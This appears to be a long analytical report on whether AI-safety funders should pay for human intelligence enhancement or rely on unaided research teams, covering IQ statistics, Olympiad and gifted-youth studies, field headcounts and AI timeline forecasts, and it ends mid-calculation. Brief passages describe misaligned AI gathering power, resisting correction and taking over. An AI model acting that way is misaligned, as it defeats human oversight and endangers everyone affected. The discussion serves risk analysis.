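# Whether to Fund the Enhancement of Human Researchers or Rely on Existing Teams in Facing AI Risk

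## The choice and the terms needed to follow it

People who want to reduce the danger from advanced AI have limited money, staff and time, and they spend much of this on research. Some of them argue that a share should go toward making researchers more capable, through drugs, training, AI tools, brain implants or genetics. Enhancement here means any deliberate investment in raising people's ability to solve hard problems. Many advocates call it "intelligence amplification" or "augmentation".

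Suppose a funder has a fixed yearly budget and a safety team of 20 people. It can spend any money it frees up on hiring more people, or it can divert a tenth of the team's resources, about two people's working time and the associated money, to enhancement. That leaves 18 people's worth of research, so each of the 18 has to get about 11% more done to restore the team's original output. Over ten years, the diverted tenth adds up to 20 researcher-years, a full year of the whole team's work. In return, the funder could get a slightly sharper team by next summer, or it could help raise a generation of brilliant people who start work around 2050, by which time superintelligence may long since have arrived.

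One argument for spending the tenth is that so few people work on enhancement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research and also writes as TsviBT, asks in *FAQ* (2026) whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the 3rd working to speed up enhancement. The figures are rhetorical, and a field may be empty because it is hopeless rather than overlooked. Much of the detailed case for enhancement also comes from Benson-Tilsen alone, so several essays that seem to agree may all reflect his view.

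### Why superintelligence might be dangerous

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it directly. They adjust a very large network until its output scores well in training, and the resulting system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable misaligned system would have reason to gather power and resist correction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several dangers, including that an advanced AI might be both misaligned and able to overpower humanity. Another is that whoever controls superintelligence takes over, which could happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners intend.

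Safety research is work meant to make advanced AI do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. Researchers call its technical core alignment. The 20-person team might train small models to misbehave and look for ways to catch them, or try to work out what a network is doing from its inner activity. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. It draws on many of the same skills, so a method that improves safety researchers would probably improve capabilities researchers too.

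One reason a safety team might need better minds, and not just more of them, is that it may get very few attempts. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), points out in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that somebody who only wants a powerful AI can learn from failure and try again, whereas somebody who wants a safe superintelligence may not survive the first serious mistake. Safety work therefore has to rely on theory where other kinds of engineering rely on trial and error. Researchers who expect AI to improve in small steps reply that weaker systems give plenty of practice beforehand. They disagree with the pessimists about how far that practice carries over to a system smarter than the people testing it.

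Pessimism on that point leads easily to the threshold view, that making superintelligence safe takes more ability than today's best researchers have, so more hours from them will not be enough. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that alignment is likely solvable in principle but looks far beyond present researchers on the first critical try. It says that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein", an improvement it calls "modest", might have a chance. Another page on the site, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, says such people might notice when they were rationalising and might stop expecting a clever-sounding idea to work when it does not. If the threshold view is right, two more hires are worth close to nothing to the funder. Otherwise they add roughly a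 tenth more research, and enhancement has to do better than that.

### What IQ measures, and what counts as a gain

Most claims about enhancement are stated in terms of IQ. An IQ test is a set of tasks in areas such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory, with scores scaled so that the average is 100. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor in their scores general intelligence. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. One SD is 15 IQ points, and about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Scores above that range quickly become rare.

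| SDs above average | IQ | People at or above this level, if scores follow the normal bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion |

The bottom rows are extrapolation. Nobody can calibrate a test at an IQ of 190, because that would require scores from billions of people. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) nevertheless sets a goal of creating many people at seven SDs. The normal curve predicts less than one person at that level among all the humans who have ever lived.

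IQ also misses a good deal. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. The definition includes wisdom, good judgement, creativity and philosophical ability, but not kindness, determination or conscientiousness. The paper uses IQ as a stand-in because it is fairly easy to measure, and a trait that nobody can measure is hard to increase. Benson-Tilsen admits that raising only the measurable traits could distort things somehow. This is a serious concern for a safety team, because a researcher with an IQ of 150 can still spend five years on the wrong question.

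Scores can also rise without any gain in ability, because people get better at IQ tests with practice. TsviBT (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, calls a gain genuine only if it increases the ability to solve hard problems, which excludes staying awake longer, a better mood, and the lifting of brain fog. A funder has reason to be less strict, because two extra alert hours a week from a tired researcher are worth paying for unless the threshold view is right.

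Benson-Tilsen sorts gains in general intelligence by size, using admittedly arbitrary cut-offs. Weak enhancement adds less than 1 SD, medium enhancement 1 to 2.5 SD, and strong enhancement more than 2.5 SD, or about 38 IQ points. *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses the terms loosely, describing strong enhancement as "30 or 50 IQ points", although 30 points is a medium gain by these cut-offs. For a researcher with an IQ of 130, a gain of half an SD would mean reaching a level found in one person in 160, which some colleagues may already have. A gain of three SDs would bring the same researcher to a level found in one person in 3.5 million.

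A small gain can still matter if very many people get it, because it increases the number of people with exceptionally high intelligence. Raising everybody's IQ by half an SD would make IQs of 160 and above about seven times as common. Giving the same gain to a team of 20 has no such effect. Training and AI tools are better measured in extra research per year than in SDs, since they mostly change how much a person gets done rather than their general intelligence.

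### How long each kind of help takes

The delay is the time from funding a method to the first extra research it yields. The deadline is the date after which further safety research can no longer affect how superintelligence turns out. A method whose delay runs past the deadline yields its research too late to affect the outcome, however large the gain. A halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more powerful AI, would move the deadline back.

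Drugs, training and AI tools take months, and the team can try them on its current researchers and drop them if they don't help. The 18 remaining researchers need only 11% more output to break even. This is a lower bar than the one in the *Overview*, where Benson-Tilsen judges methods by whether they can produce geniuses and dismisses nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking), brain training and large language models in one word each.

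No one can say how long gene editing in adults or brain implants would take to develop. No one yet knows which change would make an adult much smarter, so researchers would have to find out by experiment. Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that each experiment probably takes at least months, and more likely years, and that many cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Benson-Tilsen guesses that the work would take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The *Overview* estimates that present implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Each tenfold increase may take a research project of several years. These are one person's estimates, and a single surprising result could shorten the wait a great deal.

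Reprogenetics covers the techniques that let parents choose or change the genes of their future children. However good these techniques become, they will take two decades or more to produce researchers, because the children have to grow up. Parents can already choose among embryos using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Companies sell this mainly as a way to lower the risk of disease. Much stronger methods are still in development.

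Estimates differ on how long enhanced children would take to become researchers. TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, proposed enhancement to effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and time. A commenter, Riccardo Zucco, objected that a child born now would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. TsviBT answered that 15 to 20 was possible, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at around 20. Von Neumann is an optimistic benchmark even for enhanced children. The wait begins only once the technique works, so if a strong version were ready in five years, the first researchers it produced would start work around 2050.

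### What "unaided" means

An unaided team is a safety research team that has received no investment in enhancement. It may still use ordinary office software and commercial AI tools, as most teams do by late 2026. Those tools can already do a good part of some research jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its AI agents on a problem in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Results were measured by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. Two human researchers spent seven days improving on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23%. The agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours between them, and closed almost all of the remaining gap.

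The agents had a single score to raise, while much of a safety team's work has no such measure. The result still changes the funder's comparison, which is now between 20 people with tools anyone can buy and 18 people with those tools and some further enhancement. An improvement the team would have gained anyway from the next commercial model does not count as a return on the tenth spent on enhancement.

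### The debate and the questions it leaves

Yudkowsky (2008) preferred direct work on AI. In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the forum LessWrong, preferred to pursue enhancement first. Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was doubtful in 2013. By 2023 Yudkowsky was recommending enhancement. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, opened a grant round dedicated to it.

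Whether the funder should give up the tenth depends on the following questions. A firm answer to an early question can make some later ones unnecessary.

1. What holds present research teams back: too few hours, or a lack of ability that hiring cannot mend?
2. How much time is left before the deadline, and how much would a halt add?
3. What do drugs, brain stimulation and training do for a researcher who is already good?
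4. How much more can a human team get out of AI tools than it gets anyway?
5. How large a gain could gene editing, embryo selection and brain implants bring, and would it come in time?
6. Would smarter people speed up safety research more than they speed up AI development?
7. At what point does enhancement take more from safety research than it gives back?
8. How, then, should the funder divide the budget?

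## Finding out what holds current research teams back

A safety team can fail because it lacks good ideas or the means to carry them out. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of the field, looked for past projects that might show how many researchers safety needs. One offered two extremes, about 400,000 full-time staff for the Apollo moon programme and one person, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. Apollo needed an enormous amount of work, which hiring supplied, but hiring more seventeenth-century astronomers might have improved the tables of planetary positions without producing the law of gravitation.

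If safety research resembles Apollo, the funder's team of 20 is short of hours, staff, computing power or access to AI models, and money can fix most of that. Two more researchers can run experiments that are now waiting, and more computing power can cut a month's wait to a day. Access is harder to buy, since a team outside the big AI companies can put questions to their models but usually can't look inside them. On the threshold view, safety research needs a discovery like Newton's law of gravitation, and no one alive is capable of making it.

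A team can have both problems at once. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies five weak points in how people supervise AI. One is limited attention. AI systems produce more than people can read, so extra reviewers help. Another is that people can't verify work beyond their own expertise, and adding reviewers who also lack that expertise doesn't help. The other three are biased judgement, conflicting values, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which don't fit neatly under either problem.

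### The case for the threshold view

Dai made the basic argument in 2011. It has four steps.

1. Below some level of ability, people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. Below some level, which may be a different one, they have almost no chance of building a dangerous one.
2. A safe superintelligence has to do everything a dangerous one does and be safe as well, so it takes at least as much ability to build.
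3. Humans seem only just able to build a dangerous one.
4. It would be a strange coincidence if the two levels were the same. Probably, then, humans have enough ability to build the dangerous kind and too little to build the safe kind.

Dai offered this argument as an intuition, and it depends mostly on step 3. If humans had ability to spare for building dangerous AI, they might have enough to build safe AI too. One commenter thought humans were well past the minimum, given a few centuries. Another pointed out that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species got from windmills to space shuttles. Dai replied that only the next hundred years or so mattered. That reply weakens the claim to saying that humans can't build safe AI in time, and extra researchers can make up for at least some of a shortage of time.

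The way companies build AI today somewhat supports step 4. Developers can make a network more powerful without understanding why it works, but being sure of its goals seems to require much more understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the safe kind might be especially hard because researchers have to both find a solution and know that they have found it. On If Anyone Builds It, they compare today's researchers with the alchemists, who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Nuclear physics can do this, and knowing how ought to feel different from having an exciting theory, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Modern scientists also cling to pet theories until evidence has refuted them several times. Usually that only wastes time, but with superintelligence the first refutation might be fatal.

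They contrast this with Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would still make many mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident.

Hiring might not solve the alchemists' problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 proposals for making superintelligence safe would work, and that a good researcher accepts 90% of the sound proposals and wrongly accepts 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the researcher accepts 90 that would work and 1,980 that would not, so only about 4% of the accepted proposals would work. Doubling the staff doubles the number of proposals but doesn't change that percentage. For 95% of the accepted proposals to work, a researcher working alone would have to wrongly accept only about 1 in 2,000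 unsound proposals.

But researchers can check each other's work. Suppose five of them, each no better than before, must all agree before the team accepts a proposal. If their mistakes are independent, about 59 sound proposals and 3 unsound ones get through, so about 95% of the proposals the team accepts are sound. Five ordinary judges can therefore match one extraordinary judge, though they also reject 41 proposals that would have worked. If all five have the same blind spot, however, checks by the other four add nothing. The alchemists were in this position because none of them knew that atoms had nuclei.

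Safety researchers' mistakes appear not to be independent. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher regrets not admitting that they worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it. The researcher also suspects that Yudkowsky's early influence led the whole group to put too much into technical research. People who took their starting assumptions from the same person may well miss the same things.

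Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes a case where even wide checking failed. Cryptographers published security proofs that the whole research community could inspect, and anyone who found a flaw stood to gain from publishing it. Some of these systems still turned out years later to be insecure, because the proof rested on a wrong assumption. Dai would put more trust in a safety solution that thousands of world-class researchers had examined over years or decades. That remedy requires almost nothing except a great many hours of work from very able people. Yudkowsky and Soares think even enhanced researchers would need years or decades, which is one reason they want a halt first.

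The claim that people smarter than Einstein would spot their own errors is the weakest part of the case, because there is no known example of such a person. The record of the greatest scientists is not very encouraging, since Newton spent years on alchemy and Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Either the ability to spot one's own errors emerges only at a level of intelligence above theirs, or it is separate from intelligence.

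### Three replies

Muehlhauser rejected the threshold view in 2013, guessing that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against people building unsafe AI. Muehlhauser did not show the reasoning behind this estimate. Counted from 2013, the work would end between 2063 and 2163. Someone who accepts the estimate can still think that present teams have enough ability but will fail because they have too little time.

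Whether hiring could shorten those 50 to 150 years depends on how well researchers can divide the work. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can divide it well. Progress in alignment often consists of learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand most of these failures before they know where to look. Researchers who work in parallel without that understanding tend to repeat one another's work. If that is right, ten times as many researchers would finish sooner, but would be far less than ten times as fast.

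Muehlhauser also thought that people of this kind, if they failed, would probably fail because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about wisdom, patience, humility and "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system has a flaw until someone shows otherwise. If a researcher's output depends on intelligence multiplied by these traits, a large rise in IQ adds little for someone who lacks patience. Benson-Tilsen lists this as a possible objection to enhancement, but doesn't believe every objection on the list. If the objection is sound, there may well be a threshold, but a funder who pays to raise IQ is paying for the wrong trait.

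A third reply is that safety researchers are making progress by trial and error. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, outperformed two human researchers by trying things and checking a score. The alchemist argument doesn't apply to that work, because a bad idea shows up in the score within hours. But it still applies to whether a method that works on today's models will hold for a system smarter than its testers, which no score yet measures.

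Very few people work on that question through theory. In the 2025 headcount, the active groups listed under agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems behave) or theoretical safety research had 12 of the about 600 staff. Some theorists surely work in groups with other labels. Even so, the field has employed too few theorists to conclude that more would be useless.

### What extra ability yields at the very top

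If ability stopped mattering above some high level, enhancing people who are already very able would be pointless. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) tested whether this happens in mathematics. They followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. They matched contestants' scores, out of 42, to doctorates, and to publications and citations up to 2015, and compared people from the same country who competed in the same year.

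Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Compounded over one standard deviation, which was 11 points, that is about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations, among people who were all already exceptional. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

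The differences were even larger for the highest achievements. A gold medallist who went on to a mathematics doctorate was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about 0.2% of the contestants, or roughly nine, won a Fields Medal.

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) used a wider set of 126 science prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics Olympiad had won one, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists. Caltech had the best record of any university they examined, at one in 862 undergraduates. They found no prizes among biology Olympiad contestants, so the result may depend a good deal on something particular to mathematics.

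The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) covers more fields. It began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review of such research. Researchers found most of them by giving the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to children of about 12. Because the exam is meant for 17-year-olds, it can distinguish between very able children who would all get full marks on a test for their own age.

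Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided over 2,300 participants in the top 1% of ability into quarters by their scores at 13, and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. They concluded that differences within the top 1% matter, and that the apparent levelling-off in other research comes from poor study design. The kind of ability matters too. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reviews findings that participants stronger in mathematics than in verbal skills tended towards science and engineering, while those with the opposite balance tended towards the humanities, but nobody knows which balance suits safety research.

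High mathematical ability did not guarantee a senior academic career. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2015) followed up two cohorts after four decades. The participants had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, but only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

Circumstances also made a great difference. Lubinski (2006) compared three American studies of people in the top 1% of ability. In a study that began in 1920, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. The figures were 30% and 5% in a study from 1960, and 28% and 24% in SMPY's first two cohorts, from the 1970s. The share of women earning doctorates thus rose about fivefold between the last two studies, while the ability cut-off stayed the same. Agarwal and Gaule found a similar waste of talent across countries. Contestants from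 low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A funder who wants more ability can therefore look for people who already have it but lack the opportunity to use it.

These studies give limited support to the threshold view. They compare people who differ in ability, but nobody in them became more able through an intervention, so an enhanced researcher might not perform like someone who was always at that level. Nor can any study of living people show how someone more able than all of them would perform. Agarwal and Gaule leave open how much of an Olympiad score comes from practice. They also note that contest problems have known solutions and a short time limit, while researchers must find their own questions. Most importantly, mathematicians can check a proof, so high scorers' success in mathematics is weak evidence that they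 would notice a mistake in a field where nobody can yet check the answer, which is the skill Yudkowsky and Soares care about.

### How many people work on safety, and who does not

The 2025 headcount found about 600 full-time staff in technical safety research and 500 in other safety work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, a rate that would bring their number to roughly 730 by late 2026. The author went through team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive estimate for each organisation.

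The true number is probably higher. The count includes 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought there were more than 40. Another noticed that each new edition raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including company and university researchers.

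Yearly funding is harder to estimate because companies do much of the work and don't generally publish their safety budgets. Staff numbers allow a rough estimate. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, the 1,100 people in the headcount cost $220 million, including $120 million for technical research. These figures exclude computing power. At the same rate, the two posts the funder may divert are worth $400,000 a year.

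Even the highest of these counts is tiny compared with the number of very able people in the world. By Dai's initial estimate, in a 2026 comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on AI risk. Ten years earlier, one could have explained this by saying they had never thought about it, but AI is now impossible to overlook. Dai infers that strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little for what Dai considers humanity's main weakness, and might create harder strategic problems.

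The objection is more persuasive because Dai favours enhancement, alongside a pause in AI development. Dai had also written elsewhere that humans are "really terrible at strategy".

Dai's number was too high because it was calculated as if the whole world had the average IQ of the rich countries used to set the scale. Recalculations with national data lowered it to 7.5 million and then to between 6 and 7 million. The correction barely affects the argument, because even if all 1,100 people in the headcount had IQs above 145, they would be fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the people who do.

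However, their absence has other explanations. The field has about a thousand jobs and could not employ a million geniuses if they applied. Some able people have considered the danger and think it small. Geography also matters, since the recalculation that gave 7.5 million placed 6.1 million of them in East Asia, while the headcount lists only one technical group in China, with ten staff. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence about strategic competence than Dai suggests, though it does show that ability alone does not bring people to the problem. This is a bigger worry for a funder who hopes to raise a brilliant generation than for one enhancing 18 people who have already chosen to work on safety.

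### Telling the shortages apart in a team

A funder can learn a good deal from a few weeks with the team.

| Check | Suggests a shortage of hours or means | Suggests a shortage of ideas or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what is holding up each planned experiment | Staff time, computing power or access to a model | Nobody can name an experiment that would change their mind |
| See what the last hire or computing grant changed | Planned work finished sooner | More papers appeared, and the same questions stayed open |
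| Compare researchers' written forecasts with results | Events they called 90% likely happen about 90% of the time | Such events happen far less often |
| With the team's consent, plant flawed arguments in its internal reviews | Different reviewers catch different flaws | Everyone misses the same flaws |
| Ask why each person chose their topic | They give reasons that survive questioning | Somebody they admire works on it |

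Forecasts and planted flaws are the most informative because they measure the two quantities in the invented example: how often a researcher accepts a bad idea, and whether colleagues accept the same ones. They are still only a proxy, because a researcher can forecast next month's experiment well and have very poor judgment about superintelligence.

None of these checks can establish the threshold view, because it concerns everyone now working on the problem, and a team without good ideas may just have hired the wrong people. Before paying for enhancement, the funder can bring in two or three exceptional outsiders for several months, preferably people who don't share the team's assumptions. If they make progress on a question that has been stuck for years, the ability the team lacked already exists, and recruitment is the cheaper way to get it. If they get no further, the threshold view becomes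 somewhat more likely, though a few months is a short trial for a problem that may take decades.

A funder who mistakes a shortage of hours for a shortage of ideas gives up two people's research every year, while experiments that are ready to run go unstaffed. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a team that hires when it lacks judgement looks productive. In the invented example, doubling the staff produces 90 more good proposals and 1,980 more bad ones that the team believes are good, and an AI company might act on one of the bad ones.

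## Estimating how much time there is, with and without a halt to AI development

A funder who concludes that the team lacks ideas rather than working hours still has to ask whether enhanced researchers could start work before the deadline. An enhancement method contributes only the research done after its delay ends and before the deadline. Researchers who start work in 2050 contribute nothing if the deadline is 2049, one year of work if it is 2051, and about thirty years if it is 2080.

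This makes a single best guess a poor basis for planning. A funder who plans on 2035 will reject every method with a delay of more than nine years, even if they believe there is a one in three chance that the deadline falls after 2050. Planning on 2050 instead would ignore the chance that it falls next year. The funder needs a range of possible deadlines and their probabilities to estimate, for each method, how likely the deadline is to come after the delay.

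Forecasters also predict different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) separates the time until an AI has a particular ability from the time until humans drop out of AI research, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everybody is dead. The "Point of No Return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, falls somewhere among these. It is the closest match to the deadline, but most published forecasts predict AI's abilities, so the funder has to guess how soon the deadline follows.

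### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AIs "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks", will arrive before 2028.

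Safety research could still affect what happens after the first superhuman AI researcher is built, so its arrival would not be the deadline. But once AIs do most research better than people, a drug that gets 11% more work out of a person adds very little. Better judgement might stay valuable for longer, if people still have to decide which of the AIs' results to trust.

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which the forecasters took to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had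 reported that the forecasters' dates had barely moved. At that time, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and Anthropic then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues projected the trend in several ways and put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these projections start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. An error in those inputs would probably make the projections wrong together.

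Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as one person against the US military. If companies develop AI as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". He hopes that governments will slow them down and that the true chance is lower, but he sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months.

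Christiano has no mathematical model behind these numbers and calls any figure a subjective opinion. The estimates have also risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The coin-flip estimate assumes the fastest possible development, so it isn't directly comparable with the September figures, but the tone has clearly changed.

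The deadline would have passed if a takeover had happened, but it could also pass without one if somebody built a safe superintelligence first. Anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate should therefore give a deadline within three years at least that probability, and probably a higher one.

### Slower views

Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but somewhat too far, and gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A funder can use Mowshowitz's practical conclusion that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should none arrive that year.

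Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with what people inferred from them. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly dispute the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. They think this step depends on overcoming obstacles outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about those. Funders therefore have good reason to treat the 35–65% forecast as much less reliable than the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

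Other sceptics doubt that AI is as capable in practice as it is in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that AI used inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration caused the alarm, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

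*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will set the pace of social change more than AI's abilities will. This is a strong reason to expect gradual effects on the economy but a weaker reason to expect a late deadline, because a misaligned system that could seize power would not need to be adopted throughout the economy first.

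The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast is the most useful slow one for this purpose because it concerns something very close to the deadline. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He chose this definition partly because it marks "the deadline for alignment". One reason for delay is that even a brilliant AI might begin like a brilliant graduate, with no experience of the job. Ord thinks it might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

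In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The interval is wide because well-informed people disagree by decades, and Ord sees no good reason to assume that those on one side are all mistaken. Even people known for short forecasts have given wide ranges. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years.

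Both of these forecasts predate METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. A funder should probably make Ord's early dates somewhat earlier. The past 18 months are much weaker evidence about how likely a deadline after 2050 is.

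### What late deadlines are worth

Benson-Tilsen's case for slow enhancement assumes only that people should not be confident that advanced AI will arrive soon, where "confident" means something like a probability above 80% that it arrives within 15 years. The case doesn't assume that AI will stall. Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons against such confidence.

One reason is that today's AI may owe its skill to imitation. It performs best where people have left plenty of examples, needs far more examples than a person to learn something new, and in Benson-Tilsen's view is still poor at inventing concepts. Rapid progress would then show how much human thinking companies have copied, not that they have found the ideas needed for a general intelligence. The other reason is that AI mostly speeds up coding, while the most important research was never limited by coding speed.

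Progress in mathematics in autumn 2026 has weakened this case. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told the Toronto audience that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had seen. That progress is hard to explain as copying answers that people already had. Ord raised a narrower doubt in July that still stands, which is that proving a statement is different from deciding which questions matter or founding a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. If AI research depends mainly on rare ideas of that kind, the wait could still be long.

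The argument for slow methods needs only a modest chance of a late deadline. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this by assuming that AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can take over the world) has a fixed chance *h* of arriving each year, so the probability that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The table shows this probability for two values of *h*, beside figures interpolated from Ord's forecast and rounded figures from Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast.

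| Forecast | Deadline more than 3 years away | More than 10 years | More than 24 years (after 2050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance each year | 73% | 35% | 8% |
| 5% chance each year | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Ord | 90% | 57% | 34% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, since shortened | about 70% | about 25% | about 10% |

A method that works within months would be ready in time in nearly all of these futures, while one that produces its first researchers around 2050 would be ready in time in between a twelfth and a third of them. That greatly reduces the slower method's expected value, but it could still be worth funding if its effect were large enough. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing books. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so that risk reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

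Benson-Tilsen then asks what it would be worth to bring a slow solution forward. Suppose that enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years, and that extra funding would make it happen in 40. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived in between:

(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

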